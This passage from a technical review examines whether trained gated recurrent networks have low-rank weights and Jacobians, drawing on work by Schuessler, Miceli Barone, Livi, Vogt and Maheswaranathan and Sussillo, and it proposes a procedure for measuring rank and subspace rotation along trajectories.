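When Gu and colleagues forced the weights of a 128-unit divisive network to have a rank of at most 8, 16, 24 or 32, it still tracked the angle well, and its energy rank ended up at about 4. The task therefore requires few directions, and its difficulty does not explain the high rank of the gated networks.

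### A low-rank change on a full-rank start

To separate what training adds from what was there before, write the trained weights as

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W,$$

where $W_0$ is the random start and $\Delta W$ is the change. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020), in *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, found that $\Delta W$ can have low rank even though nothing in the training forces it to. They trained 256-unit tanh networks without gates on three tasks: remembering the signs of recent pulses, judging whichever of two signals a cue indicates, and comparing two pulses separated by a delay. They then kept $W_0$ whole and cut $\Delta W$ down to its strongest directions. Between 2 and 10 directions were enough to bring the error below 5% of its initial value.

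A linear network shows why. Let a constant input enter through the vector $p$, let the output be the activity along the vector $q$, and train the network to reach a target output. At the start of training, the weights change in proportion to

$$B^{\mathsf T}q\,p^{\mathsf T}B^{\mathsf T}, \qquad B = (I-W_0)^{-1}.$$

This matrix has rank one because there is only one input vector and one output vector, although $B$ has full rank. More directions appear as training continues, but the second singular value of $\Delta W$ at first grows only as the cube of training time. The network usually reaches its target before that value becomes large.

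Schuessler and colleagues also tested an LSTM with two layers of 256 units on classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The final recurrent weights had full rank, and only their largest singular values differed visibly from those of the starting weights. The change in the weights during training was again approximately low-rank. Adding only ten directions of this change to the starting weights gave the accuracy of the fully trained network. When they truncated the final weights instead, they needed more than half of the 256 directions to come close to that accuracy.

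In this experiment, the matrices for the three gates and the new content were stacked on top of one another to form a single matrix. Ten directions therefore means that all four changes respond to the same ten patterns of activity in a layer, not ten patterns each.

A low-rank change can be important and still barely affect the rank of the total. For example, a random 256 × 256 matrix with entries of variance 1/256 has an energy rank of about 198. Adding the rank-one matrix $3uu^{\mathsf T}$, where $u$ is a unit vector, only lowers the energy rank to about 197. But the total now has an eigenvalue of about 3, while all its other eigenvalues have a modulus of at most about 1. In a leaky network near zero, only disturbances along the corresponding eigenvector grow quickly.

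Whether the change is low-rank depends on how the network is trained. Schuessler and colleagues chose a small learning rate for the LSTM. With higher rates, the change replaced the starting weights and had a much higher rank. The starting weights matter too. In *How Connectivity Structure Shapes Rich and Lazy Learning in Neural Circuits*, Liu, Baratin and colleagues (2024) trained networks without gates from starting weights of equal size but different rank. They found that low-rank starting weights generally led to larger weight changes, except when those weights already matched the task. Training thus tends to alter full-rank random starting weights, which are standard for GRUs and LSTMs, the least.

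Tumma, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Low-Rank and Sparse Recurrent Connectivity for Robust Closed-Loop Control*, report the opposite in networks that learned to play a video game, where the changes were larger than the starting weights, as measured by the sum of squared entries. They infer that the changes also had a higher rank, but size doesn't determine rank, since multiplying a rank-one matrix by 100 leaves its rank at one. Their result shows that the random starting weights need not dominate, but leaves open whether the changes had low rank.

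### Which weights should a prediction use?

A prediction about disturbances has to use the total weights, $W_0 + \Delta W$, because the Jacobian contains them. At a given state and input, the coupling part of an LSTM's Jacobian is a sum of weight matrices with rescaled rows, so it splits exactly into a contribution from $W_0$ and one from $\Delta W$. In the film-review network, $\Delta W$ has rank 10, so its contribution has rank at most 10 in each layer.

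However, the contribution from $W_0$ is not negligible. Each of the four starting matrices in that network turns a disturbance of length 1 into one of length about 0.58, spread over all the units, before the gates and slopes reduce it. Even a disturbance that $\Delta W$ maps to zero can therefore reach every other unit in the layer within one step.

Over several steps, even the effect of the change is not confined to ten directions, because $W_0$ mixes the units at every step and so turns the row space of the change, just as unequal gates do. The bound from the previous sections then grows by ten directions per step. The sentences averaged about 20 words, and the bound reaches 200 by the end of a sentence of that length.

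The theory of Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic assumes that the random part of the weights is unrelated to the low-rank part. Training breaks this assumption because the directions of $\Delta W$ depend on $W_0$, as the factor $B$ in the linear example shows. A prediction that treats $W_0$ as random noise and uses only $\Delta W$ would miss this dependence. To test how much it matters, Schuessler and colleagues shuffled the entries of $W_0$ in their trained networks without gates and left $\Delta W$ unchanged. Unless the starting weights were very weak, performance dropped sharply, because $\Delta W$ works only with the particular $W_0$ on which the network trained.

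The change is still useful for finding out what a network learned, since it isolates a few directions that training made important. But it is not enough to identify silent disturbances, because a disturbance perpendicular to the row space of $\Delta W$ avoids only the coupling that training added and can still act through the initial weights.

### Gated networks with low-rank weights by design

If training does not produce low-rank weights, one can impose them by training the factors $M$ and $N$ instead of $W$. *Low-rank passthrough neural networks* (Miceli Barone, 2016) does this for every recurrent matrix of a GRU. Miceli Barone reasoned that a gated network carries most of its state forward, so the weights only have to compute the few updates needed at each step.

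One test was to classify handwritten digits from their 784 pixels, which the network received one at a time in a fixed scrambled order. Some networks also had a trainable diagonal matrix added to each low-rank matrix:

| Recurrent matrices | Units | Rank of the low-rank part | Parameters | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 128 | – | 51,000 | 92.8% |
| Low-rank | 128 | 24 | 20,200 | 91.8% |
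| Low-rank | 512 | 4 | 19,500 | 91.3% |
| Low-rank plus diagonal | 128 | 24 | 20,600 | 93.5% |
| Low-rank plus diagonal | 256 | 24 | 41,200 | 94.7% |

A 128-unit GRU of rank 24 also learned to add two marked numbers from a sequence of 750. In the copying task, the network has to reproduce ten symbols after a gap of 500 steps. An unrestricted 128-unit GRU learned this, with update gates that started at about 0.98. Miceli Barone could not get a low-rank GRU to learn it at any rank below 64, above which it would have more parameters than the unrestricted one. A GRU of rank 50 did learn it when a diagonal was added to its low-rank weights.

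Training can fail to find a solution that exists, so the failure does not prove that copying requires high-rank weights. Miceli Barone suggests that the diagonal helps because it lets each unit directly control how much of the input it takes in.

Adding a diagonal matrix to a low-rank one gives it full rank, but this does little to weaken a prediction about spread, because a diagonal matrix connects no unit to any other. If all three of a GRU's recurrent weight matrices are low-rank plus diagonal, its Jacobian is a diagonal matrix plus a matrix of rank at most $r_h+r_r+r_z$. The diagonal part now includes each unit's connection to itself as well as its update gate, but the earlier argument about rank still applies. The weights of ordinary trained GRUs are therefore worth testing for approximate low-rank-plus-diagonal structure, which can't be detected from the energy rank of the whole matrix.

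The most extreme example is a GRU that Miceli Barone trained to predict the next character of English text. It had 6,985 units, and all three matrices shared an $N$ with only 64 columns. Its reset gate acts after the weights, so at each step the units can influence one another only through 64 fixed combinations of their values. This GRU predicted slightly better than an unrestricted one with 3,298 units and 13 times as many parameters. An LSTM with rank 300 plus a diagonal also outperformed an unrestricted LSTM with the same number of parameters.

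Tumma and colleagues tested low-rank weights in a control task. They trained recurrent networks on recordings of an expert playing the video game Seaquest, then had the networks play the game, so that each action affected the next input. Low-rank LSTMs did worse than full-rank ones under normal conditions. When the researchers altered the images in ways that did not occur in training, low-rank networks of every recurrent type tested generally did as well as higher-rank ones, and often better. GRUs played poorly at most ranks. The researchers also removed randomly chosen connections from some of the networks. This generally destroys the low rank of the product $MN^{\mathsf T}$, so only the networks without removed connections are relevant here.

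The best player under altered conditions was a low-rank closed-form continuous-time network (CfC). Its update is

$$h_t = g_t\odot a_t + (1-g_t)\odot b_t,$$

where $g_t$ is a gate, and $a_t$ and $b_t$ are two tanh candidates. All three depend on $h_{t-1}$ through weight matrices of their own. Unlike a GRU, a CfC has no carry term, since the old state reaches the new one only through the weights. If the three matrices have rank $r$, every one-step Jacobian has its row space within the same $3r$ fixed directions. A disturbance perpendicular to all of them vanishes after one step, whatever the gates do. Gates are therefore compatible with a static low-rank prediction as long as they do not also carry the old state forward.

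### Task performance and disturbances

If a low-rank network performs well, its rank is enough for the task. Surprisingly few directions are enough for several tasks, so ordinary trained GRUs may not use all the directions that their near-full rank provides. This does not show that an ordinary trained network would work with so few, because the low-rank networks were trained with the restriction from the start. Reducing the film-review LSTM's total weights after training required keeping more than half the directions.

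Performance is a much weaker guide to how disturbances spread. A disturbance can reach every unit without changing accuracy if it stays in directions that don't affect the output, while one confined to a single unit can change the answer if the output depends on that unit. Hawes and Nolan's ungated network also needed far fewer modes to earn most of the reward than to correct a disturbance.

The altered images come closest to a test because they disturb the state through the input. But Tumma and colleagues measured the resulting game scores, which also depend on how the network processes images and chooses actions. They explain the robustness of low-rank networks by how the recurrent weights alone stretch a disturbance, which for an LSTM omits the carry term and the gates. They acknowledge a related problem, that the eigenvalues of the weights are a less reliable guide to how long a gated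 network remembers.

In the digit-reading GRU with 512 units and rank 4, the weights can pass a disturbance between units in at most eight new directions per step. This bound reaches 512 after 64 of the 784 pixels and is uninformative from then on. Whether disturbances stay within a few directions for the whole image or fill all 512 cannot be determined from the network's 91.3% accuracy. Finding out requires computing the Jacobians along the states the network visits.

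## Jacobian rank measured along trajectories

In trained recurrent networks, long Jacobian products usually act along only a few directions. Long products of full-rank matrices do the same, so this is not evidence of low-rank weights. To test a static low-rank prediction, we need to know the rank of the coupling part at single steps and how far its row and column spaces rotate as the input and state change. None of the studies below reports either quantity for a trained LSTM or GRU, though such measurements may exist elsewhere.

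### Four matrices with different ranks

Researchers measure the rank of several related matrices, and the choice of matrix can decide the result. Take a leaky network with 64 units, three input channels and $\alpha=0.1$. Let its weights be $W=uu^{\mathsf T}$, where $u$ has length 1. At state zero all slopes are 1, so

$$J = 0.9\,I + 0.1\,uu^{\mathsf T}.$$

A disturbance along $u$ persists unchanged, while one in any perpendicular direction shrinks by 10% per step. This gives the following ranks:

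| Matrix | Algebraic rank | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| One-step Jacobian | 64 | 52 |
| Coupling part | 1 | 1 |
| Jacobian product over 50 steps | 64 | 1.002 |
| Input-to-state Jacobian | at most 4 | at most 4 |

The last matrix holds the derivatives of the current state with respect to every input so far. Its rank is small because each input enters through the same three columns of $V$ and the weights can only add the direction $u$. Only the coupling part has the same rank as the weights.

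One-step Jacobians can also differ from their products in whether they make disturbances grow. In *Learning infinite context windows in recurrent architectures via spatial neural computing* (2026), Salvador-Pomarol, Montanari and colleagues examine gradients by holding the one-step Jacobian fixed at its value at one moment. They point out that stability at every such moment does not guarantee a stable product. In the earlier two-unit network with alternating reset gates, for example, every disturbance fades under either input alone, but disturbances grow when the inputs alternate.

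The rank measures also don't depend on the coupling part's overall size. Multiplying it by 0.001 changes neither its stable rank nor its 99% energy rank. If nearly all update gates in a GRU are close to 1, the coupling part may have a high stable rank while passing almost nothing between units. Studies should therefore report the singular values as well as the rank.

For an LSTM, one also has to decide what counts as the state. Suppose an LSTM has no recurrent weights and its forget gates stay at 0.99. A disturbance of the cell state then fades slowly, but the derivative of the new hidden state with respect to the old hidden state is zero. A Jacobian restricted to the hidden state would therefore not capture this memory.

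### Real inputs, zero input and averages

The same trained network can amplify disturbances under one input and suppress them under another. Laurent and von Brecht showed this in *A Recurrent Neural Network Without Chaos* (2016) with a 228-unit LSTM trained to predict the next word of a text. With all inputs set to zero, two trajectories that started within about $10^{-7}$ of each other in every component eventually diverged. When the network read real words, two trajectories that started far apart converged after about 70 steps. These comparisons cover only one unit of the hidden state.

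A network's behaviour at zero input may also have little to do with how well it performs. Laurent and von Brecht built a gated network whose state always decays to zero without input, and it predicted words almost as well as an LSTM with the same number of parameters. Its test perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 106.3, compared with 105.1 for the LSTM.

Averaging Jacobians over several states does not solve the problem. The zebrafish study *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* averages the Jacobians from its eleven artificial states of equal activity. It sets the external inputs to zero, including the signal for whether the simulated fish is swimming, so all eleven Jacobians describe a fish at rest. In the early part of the visual circuit, each unit keeps 99% of its old value per step at rest and 99.8% while swimming. After 256 steps, the carry term alone leaves about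 8% of a disturbance at rest but 60% while swimming. The averaged matrix contains only the resting value of 99%. The study does measure the difference separately, by activating units and tracking how the activity decays in each condition.

The choice of equal activities hides a second effect. A few units in the circuit have a threshold that depends on two signals, one from each side of the brain, through

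$$\min(0.8\,a,\ b),$$

where $a$ is the activity of a unit on the opposite side and $b$ that of a unit on the same side. If $a$ and $b$ are equal and positive, the minimum is always $0.8a$, so a small change in $b$ has no effect on the threshold. Ten of the eleven states are of this kind, and in the other one both signals are zero. When the fish sees something that makes $b$ less than 80% of $a$, the roles reverse and only $b$ affects the threshold. The average gives almost no sign of this connection.

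A low-rank prediction can hold for the average Jacobian even when it fails at every step. In the earlier two-unit GRU with $n=(1,-1)$, suppose the update gates alternate between $(0.9,\ 0.1)$ and $(0.1,\ 0.9)$. The average Jacobian is then the one for gates of $(0.5,\ 0.5)$. Equal disturbances of the two units stay silent under this average but spread under the actual sequence, as shown earlier.

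### Livi's measurements of Jacobian products

Livi measured Jacobian products on real task inputs in three kinds of 64-unit network: a plain tanh network and the two gated designs compared earlier. One gated design has a single update gate for all units, and the other has one for each unit. Both are simpler than GRUs and LSTMs.

The networks learned five tasks. In the adding task, they had to add two marked numbers from a sequence. In two others, they had to average the inputs at four fixed delays or average the last eight inputs. In the fourth, they had to output the final value of a random process. The inputs contained no information about this process, so Livi treats the task as a control. The fifth used scrambled handwritten digits, as in Miceli Barone's test, but the networks had to output the digit as a number between 0 and 1. The sequences in the other four tasks had 120 steps.

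For each task and design, Livi trained networks from 20 random seeds. He calculated the exact one-step Jacobians and multiplied them over lags of up to 40 steps, or several hundred for the digits. For each lag, he took the median over 64 pairs of start and end times.

At long lags, the top-10 energy share was generally close to 100%, whereas it would be 16% if all 64 directions were equally strong. It was also close to 100% in the control task, where there was nothing useful to learn from the inputs. This suggests that the concentration does not depend on what the networks learned.

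The main exception was the single-gate network, whose share dropped sharply at the longest lags on the adding task. Livi does not explain the drop. A single gate gives every unit the same carry factor, so the strongest directions may have died out, leaving a remainder of similar size in all directions.

The plain networks often had the most lopsided Jacobian products. On the digits, the ratio of the largest singular value to the tenth reached about $10^{16}$, the limit of the numerical precision, after about 64 steps in the plain network and 128 to 256 steps in the gated ones. Gates may slow this concentration, but the choice of optimiser could also explain the difference. Livi trained the plain networks with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, and the gated ones with ordinary gradient descent. He chose this pairing to separate the effects of gates and optimisers on learning.

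He also found that the gradients used to update the weights were more concentrated in the gated networks on every task. On the digits, the ratio of the first singular value to the tenth was 2,280 with one gate and 1,880 with one gate per unit, compared with 22 in the plain network. These gradients describe how learning changes the weights, not how a disturbance travels between units.

In one measurement, Livi split the single-step Jacobian on slowly varying inputs into the part caused by gate movement and the rest. The median ratio of the first part's largest singular value to the second's was about 0.15 with one gate and 0.04 with one gate per unit, so gate movement contributed little to the whole Jacobian. It could still be a large part of the coupling, because the rest includes the carry term.

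### Why long products look low-rank

Small differences in growth rate compound. If a disturbance keeps its size in one direction and shrinks by 10% per step in another, the first component is about 200 times as large as the second after 50 steps. The ratio of their energies, which are the squares of their sizes, is nearly 40,000.

For the 64-unit network at the start of this section, the top-10 energy share rises as follows:

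| Steps in the product | Top-10 energy share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 10 | 24% |
| 20 | 59% |
| 40 | 99% |

The weights in that example have rank one, but a plain network with weight matrix $0.9\,I+0.1\,uu^{\mathsf T}$ can have exactly the same Jacobians. This matrix has full rank and a stable rank of 52, and it equals the plain network's Jacobian at state zero. Every product, and therefore every row of the table, is the same for both networks, so we cannot determine which one has low-rank weights by measuring the products.

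In a random $64\times64$ matrix with independent entries, the ten strongest directions hold about 45% of the energy. In a product of forty such matrices, they typically hold more than 99%, even though each matrix has full rank. Full-rank weights without any special structure would therefore produce roughly the same shares as Livi's at long lags.

The weaker directions can also still matter when the product has a low stable rank, since stable rank only compares them with the strongest direction. For a prediction about disturbances, it is more useful to count the directions in which a disturbance keeps, say, at least 10% of its size.

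### Does the product of gate values predict memory?

Livi also tried to predict from the gates alone how quickly disturbances fade. For a lag of $k$ steps, his predictor is the product of the shares of new content,

$$P = (1-z_1)(1-z_2)\cdots(1-z_k),$$

averaged over units if each unit has its own gate. In a leaky network, it is simply $\alpha^k$.

The predictor fails when memory is best. As $z$ approaches 1, the network stops replacing its state and its Jacobian approaches the identity, so a disturbance persists at full size even though $P$ approaches zero. With $\alpha=0.1$ and no recurrent weights, 35% of a disturbance remains after ten steps, while the predictor gives $10^{-10}$.

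The error comes from the way Livi factors the Jacobian. For a leaky network he writes

$$J = \alpha\,\bigl(\alpha^{-1}I + DW - I\bigr)$$

and treats the factors of $\alpha$ as the main source of decay over many steps. The algebra is correct, but the matrix in brackets contains $\alpha^{-1}$, which grows as $\alpha$ shrinks and cancels the decay. What the carry term retains over $k$ steps is $(1-\alpha)^k$. The follow-up, *Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, replaces the gate product with a transport factor built from the diagonal terms of the expanded Jacobian product, and extends the method to LSTMs and GRUs.

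To test the predictor, Livi fitted the slope $s$ in

$$\log S \approx \text{constant} + s\,\log P,$$

where $S$ is the largest singular value of the Jacobian product. A slope of 1 would mean that $S$ falls with lag exactly as $P$ does. He trained leaky networks with $\alpha=0.8$ and both kinds of gated network, again with 64 units and 20 seeds, all with ordinary gradient descent. The sequences had 80 steps. One task was adding, and the other compared the early and late averages of two sine waves. The slopes before and after 800 training steps were:

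| Network | Adding | Sine waves |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky | 2.15 throughout | 2.11 → 0.42 |
| One gate for all units | 0.43 → 0.30 | 0.36 → 0.18 |
| One gate per unit | 0.55 → 0.58 | 0.35 → 0.18 |

Livi interprets slopes above 1 as evidence that the other terms in the Jacobian speed up forgetting, and slopes below 1 as evidence that they slow it down. But the carry term by itself would already produce slopes far from 1:

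| Share of new content per step | Share kept per step | Slope from the carry term alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 7.2 |

For the leaky network, this reverses the interpretation. A slope of 2.15 with $\alpha=0.8$ means that $S$ shrinks to $0.8^{2.15}$, or about 62%, of its value at each step. The carry term alone would leave 20%, so the recurrent weights make disturbances last longer. Training on the sine waves made them last longer still, with about 91% of $S$ remaining after each step. The fits to the leaky networks were nearly perfect on the adding task, but $\log P$ is just a multiple of the lag in these networks, so the close fit only shows that $S$ decays exponentially.

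The slopes of the gated networks are harder to interpret because a low slope can result from gates that mostly keep the old state, from strong recurrent weights, or from both. A fall in the slope during training could reflect a change in the gates or in how long disturbances last. Separating these effects would require comparing $S$ with the product of the shares kept, $z_1z_2\cdots z_k$. Even then, $S$ describes only the most persistent direction and contains no information about rank.

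### How many past inputs can the state distinguish?

Dobson and Ragni measure the stable rank of the input-to-state Jacobian,

$$\left[\ \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_1}\ \ \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_2}\ \cdots\ \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}\ \right].$$

Each block is a Jacobian product multiplied by the immediate effect of one input. If the blocks all point in the same few directions, the effects of different inputs overlap in the state, and later steps cannot easily separate them.

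The comparison covered three networks without gates, each with 200 units, over 100 steps. The first was a plain network. The second had an orthogonal weight matrix, which preserves the length of every disturbance before the nonlinearity is applied. In the third, the weights shifted the contents of each block of units to the next block at every step, and new inputs entered only the first block.

Before training, the stable rank of the plain network soon levelled off far below 200. The orthogonal network's rank levelled off later, but still well below 200. The shift network's rank was the only one that kept growing in proportion to the number of steps. The results were similar for independent random inputs and slowly changing inputs. After training on the adding task, the orthogonal network's rank again levelled off well below 200, and neither it nor the plain network solved the task. The shift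 network solved both the adding task and a task that required copying ten symbols after a delay of up to 250 steps.

The orthogonal network is the most informative case for low-rank predictions. All singular values of an orthogonal matrix are 1, so its weights have the highest possible stable rank, 200, but its input-to-state Jacobian has a much lower stable rank. The shift matrix also has nearly the maximum stable rank, yet its input-to-state rank keeps growing. The two networks differ in where their weights send each input, which the stable rank of the weights does not capture. Dobson and Ragni found that an orthogonal network with sixteen units per time step only matched the rank of a shift network with one unit per time step.

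These experiments do not cover gates. With a constant leak, no recurrent weights and slopes fixed at 1, every block is a multiple of the same input matrix $V$, so the rank never exceeds the number of input channels. But if the input opens different units' update gates at different times, successive inputs go into different units, somewhat as in the shift network. The rank could then rise with each step even without recurrent weights. Whether trained GRUs and LSTMs use their gates this way would have to be tested.

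### Lyapunov exponents of trained LSTMs

A network has one Lyapunov exponent for each dimension of its state. The usual way to calculate them starts with a set of perpendicular directions and applies the one-step Jacobians in order. After each step, it records how much each direction has stretched and makes the directions perpendicular again. Without this correction, they would all turn towards the fastest-growing direction. Each exponent is the average logarithm of the stretching recorded for one direction.

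Vogt, Shlizerman and colleagues applied this method to LSTMs driven by real data in *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* (2020). They trained 60 LSTMs with 512 units to predict the next character of *War and Peace*, varying the learning rate and dropout, and averaged the exponents over ten test sequences of 100 steps. Networks whose largest exponent was closer to zero made better predictions. Slow decay in one direction may help a network retain information about earlier text, which would explain this result, but Vogt and colleagues did not test that explanation.

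For a second task, they trained 256-unit LSTMs to predict human movement from motion-capture data. The average of all the exponents was the better predictor of error in this task, and higher averages went with lower error. Prediction in 20 dimensions may depend on more than one persistent direction. In the text task, the spectrum took on its general shape within the first few passes through the training data.

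However, these exponents describe only part of an LSTM. The paper's formulas differentiate the new hidden state with respect to the old one while holding the old cell state fixed. In the notation used earlier, they include only the lower-right block of the full Jacobian, $E_tA_t+Q_tW_o$, and omit everything that the forget gates carry forward. Vogt and colleagues acknowledge that they track only as many exponents as there are units and that one could include further variables.

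This omission would be especially misleading for low-rank weights. The earlier bound limits the rank of any product of such blocks to $r_f+r_i+r_c+r_o$. With four matrices of rank 2, at most eight exponents would be finite, and every other disturbance would appear to vanish immediately. In the full network, however, cells with forget gates near 1 could preserve disturbances in as many directions as there are units.

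Özalp and colleagues, whose LSTMs closely matched the leading exponents of a chaotic equation, also calculated covariant Lyapunov vectors. Each Jacobian maps the directions of these vectors onto the corresponding directions at the next step, so they show how the directions of growth and decay turn along the trajectory. The trained LSTMs reproduced these vectors as well. The vectors come close to measuring rotation, but they depend on the whole Jacobian over a long period, so they do not show whether the carry term or the coupling part causes the turning. The feedback from output to input also contributes to the Jacobian.

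Low-rank weights have a recognizable effect on the exponents when all units share the same leak or gate. In a leaky network with weights of rank $r$, the earlier result on singular values implies that at least $d-2r$ exponents equal $\ln\beta$, so the spectrum has a long flat stretch. A single gate for all units also produces a flat stretch, at the average of $\ln z_t$. If each unit has its own gate, the spectrum generally has no flat stretch, and the exponents alone can't show whether the weights have low rank.

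### Measuring rank and rotation separately

The missing measurement is straightforward to make in a trained GRU or LSTM, because all the states, gates and weights are available. It should cover the rank of the coupling part at each step and how its directions change between steps.

1. Run the network on real sequences that it did not see in training. Discard the first steps, so that the artificial starting state no longer matters.
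2. At each step, calculate the Jacobian of the full state and subtract the carry term to obtain the coupling part $C_t$. For an LSTM, this leaves the right half of the Jacobian.
3. Record the singular values of $C_t$, along with its stable rank and 99% energy rank.
4. Choose a number $k$ of leading directions. Collect the $k$ strongest directions that $C_t$ responds to in a matrix $R_t$, and the $k$ strongest that it writes into in a matrix $L_t$.
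5. For pairs of times $s$ and $t$, calculate the singular values of $R_s^{\mathsf T}R_t$ and $L_s^{\mathsf T}L_t$. These are the cosines of the principal angles.

Principal angles generalise the angle between two lines. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. The angles are all zero when the subspaces are the same and all 90° when they are orthogonal.

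The two-unit examples show why the row and column spaces need separate angles. With $m=(1,1)$ and $n=(1,-1)$, changing the update gates from $(0.9,\ 0.1)$ to $(0.1,\ 0.9)$ rotates the column space by 77°, from the line through $(0.1,\ 0.9)$ to the line through $(0.9,\ 0.1)$, and leaves the row space unchanged. Changing the reset gates from $(1,\ 1)$ to $(1,\ 0.5)$ rotates the row space by 18°. The coupling part has rank one in every case, so measuring rank alone would not detect either change.

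In large networks, the angles should be compared with a random baseline. For two random $k$-dimensional subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space, the squared cosines average $k/d$. With $k=4$ and $d=128$, that is about 3%, so an average of 30% would indicate substantial overlap even though most of the angles might look large. If several singular values are nearly equal, the choice of $k$ directions is unstable, and the angles may jump without a meaningful change in $C_t$. In that case, one can measure how much of the energy of $C_t$ lies within the subspace found at time $s$.

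It also helps to pool the coupling parts from many steps. Stacking them on top of one another gives a matrix whose row space contains every direction that the coupling responded to. Placing them side by side does the same for the directions it wrote into. Comparing the pooled energy rank with the rank at single steps distinguishes three cases:

| Rank at single steps | Pooled rank | What it means |
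|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The coupling uses the same few directions throughout |
| Low | High | It uses few directions at a time, but they turn |
| High | High | It uses many directions even at a single step |

A low rank at single steps does not imply low-rank weights, because gates can produce it. For example, a GRU could have 128 units and full-rank random weights, with five update gates at 0.1 and the other 123 at 0.99. If the input alone controls the gates, and all the reset gates and tanh slopes equal 1, the five units replacing their state receive 99.7% of the coupling energy, so the 99% energy rank is at most 5. If the input later selects five different units, the column space turns by nearly 90°. One can measure how much the gates contribute by recalculating $C_t$ at the recorded states with each unit's gates replaced by their averages over time. Any turning that remains comes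 from the tanh slopes and the other state-dependent factors.

Over several steps, unequal carry terms also turn the directions, as shown earlier. The relevant comparison is then between the row space of $C_1$ and that of

$$C_s\,Z_{s-1}\cdots Z_1,$$

which contains the original disturbances that the coupling at step $s$ responds to after the units have carried them that far. In the earlier three-unit example, this direction turns by 33° after one step of carrying and by 43° after two, while the row space of $C_s$ itself stays fixed. For an LSTM, the full carry term takes the place of each $Z$.

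Finally, one can test the prediction directly by perturbing the running network in a direction orthogonal to the pooled row space and comparing the perturbation's decay with the decay that the carry term alone would produce. The test should use sequences that did not contribute to the pooled matrix, since new inputs may open gates that stayed closed on the earlier ones.

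## How inputs change the coupling in trained networks

In a GRU trained to tell positive Yelp reviews from negative ones, words such as "not" and "extremely" change how the network responds to the next few words. A single fixed linear approximation does not capture this effect, but a model with three extra terms captures 98% of the variation between such words. The response of a trained gated network can therefore depend on context and still vary in only a few ways. Several models represent this context dependence by replacing the fixed weight matrix with one that changes over time or between contexts. How much of the static low-rank prediction still holds in these models depends mainly on whether the changing signal multiplies whole low-rank components or single units.

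### A running score on a line

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, trained a GRU to read a review one word at a time. A linear readout, $w\cdot h_t + b$, turns its state into a score. Earlier work had shown that such networks store the running score as a position on a line attractor, a line of states at which the network barely changes without input. "Awesome" moves the state one way along the line, "awful" moves it the other way, and the state then stays roughly where it is.

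Around a state $h^*$ on the line, the network behaves approximately as

$$h_t - h^* \approx J\,(h_{t-1}-h^*) + B\,x_t, \qquad B = \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}.$$

Here $J$ is the one-step Jacobian and $B$ is the input Jacobian, which gives the immediate effect of each word on the state. If $J$ and $B$ never change, the effects of words add up. "Not" would then shift the score by the same amount in "not bad" as in "not good", so the network could not handle negation.

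The trained GRU uses word order. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo shuffled the words within each test review, its accuracy fell by about 4%, close to that of a bag-of-words model, which gives each word a fixed weight and ignores order.

### How "not" changes the response to "bad"

To find the words responsible, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo started the network on the line, gave it one word, and calculated how much the input Jacobian had changed:

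$$\Delta B = B(h^{\text{mod}}) - B(h^*),$$

where $h^{\text{mod}}$ is the state after the word. They did this for the 10,000 most common words and measured the size of $\Delta B$ by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The distribution was heavy-tailed: a minority of words caused far larger changes than the rest. Words with large changes included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", but also "zero", "two" and "poisoning". Maheswaranathan and Sussillo called every word above a threshold of 0.1 a modifier. The threshold was arbitrary, but they report that their results did not depend much on it.

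They then calculated how each modifier changed the score of 100 strongly positive and 100 strongly negative words. "The" changed almost nothing. After "extremely", positive words raised the score more and negative words lowered it more. After "not", positive words counted as more negative and negative words as more positive.

A modifier has this effect by pushing the state off the line. If only blank inputs follow, the state returns over 5 to 10 steps, and until it does, the network responds differently to words. These excursions lie outside the two directions in which the network's activity varies most, so a standard plot of those two directions would not show them. A direction with little variance can matter a great deal, as in Hawes and Nolan's navigation networks.

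The excursions also have few dimensions. After removing the direction of the line itself, two components explained 96.2% of the variance among the states that follow modifiers. Negating and intensifying words lie on opposite sides of this plane. The two components differ mainly in how quickly they decay, with average decay times of 2.6 and 4.3 words. "Zero" and "five" push the state only along the faster component, which strongly affects the response to "stars", the word that often follows them.

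### A toy language with known answers

In real reviews, nobody knows exactly how much "not" should change the value of the next word, so Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also trained a GRU on an artificial language. Five of its words had values from −2 to 2. An intensifier doubled the value of the next word, and a negator reversed the values of the next four. The network had to report the running total after every word.

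This GRU also formed a line attractor, and modifiers pushed its state off the line. The input Jacobian at the displaced state predicted, on average, about 92% of the next word's effect on the score in the full network. The network therefore responds almost linearly to each word from a given state, and the modifier acts by changing that state.

The modes of the Jacobian $J$ at a nearby resting state accounted for how long each modifier's effect lasted. The intensifier "extremely" mainly activated a mode that decayed very quickly, while the negator "not" activated a pair of slower, oscillating modes. Removing the fast mode's component from the state eliminated the effect of "extremely" on "bad". Removing the oscillating pair's components eliminated the effect of "not", even when neutral words separated it from the word it modified.

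In the toy network, a fixed linear approximation (the Jacobian at one resting state) described how a disturbance fades but not how it changes the response to the next word, because that change depends on the disturbance and the word together.

### Three terms capture most of the variation

To describe this dependence in the Yelp network, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo let the input Jacobian vary linearly with the state:

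$$B(h) \approx B(h^*) + \sum_{p=1}^{P}\bigl[(h-h^*)\cdot m_p\bigr]\,A_p.$$

Each vector $m_p$ specifies one direction of displacement from the line, and the matrix $A_p$ describes how the response to every word changes as the state moves in that direction. One term captured 83% of the variation in $B$ across modifiers, two captured 96%, and three captured 98%. $B$ therefore changes in only a few ways, although each matrix $A_p$ can have any rank.

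The formula also suggested ways to improve bag-of-words models. In the extended models, 400 modifiers change the weights of the words that follow them, and the change decays exponentially. The best version has three extra sets of word weights for the modifiers and further sets for the beginning and end of a review.

| Model | Yelp accuracy | IMDb accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57% | 89.47% |
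| Modifiers rescale the ordinary word weights | 94.76% | 89.90% |
| Modifiers have extra word weights | 95.40% | 90.68% |
| The same, plus beginning and end effects | 95.63% | 90.75% |
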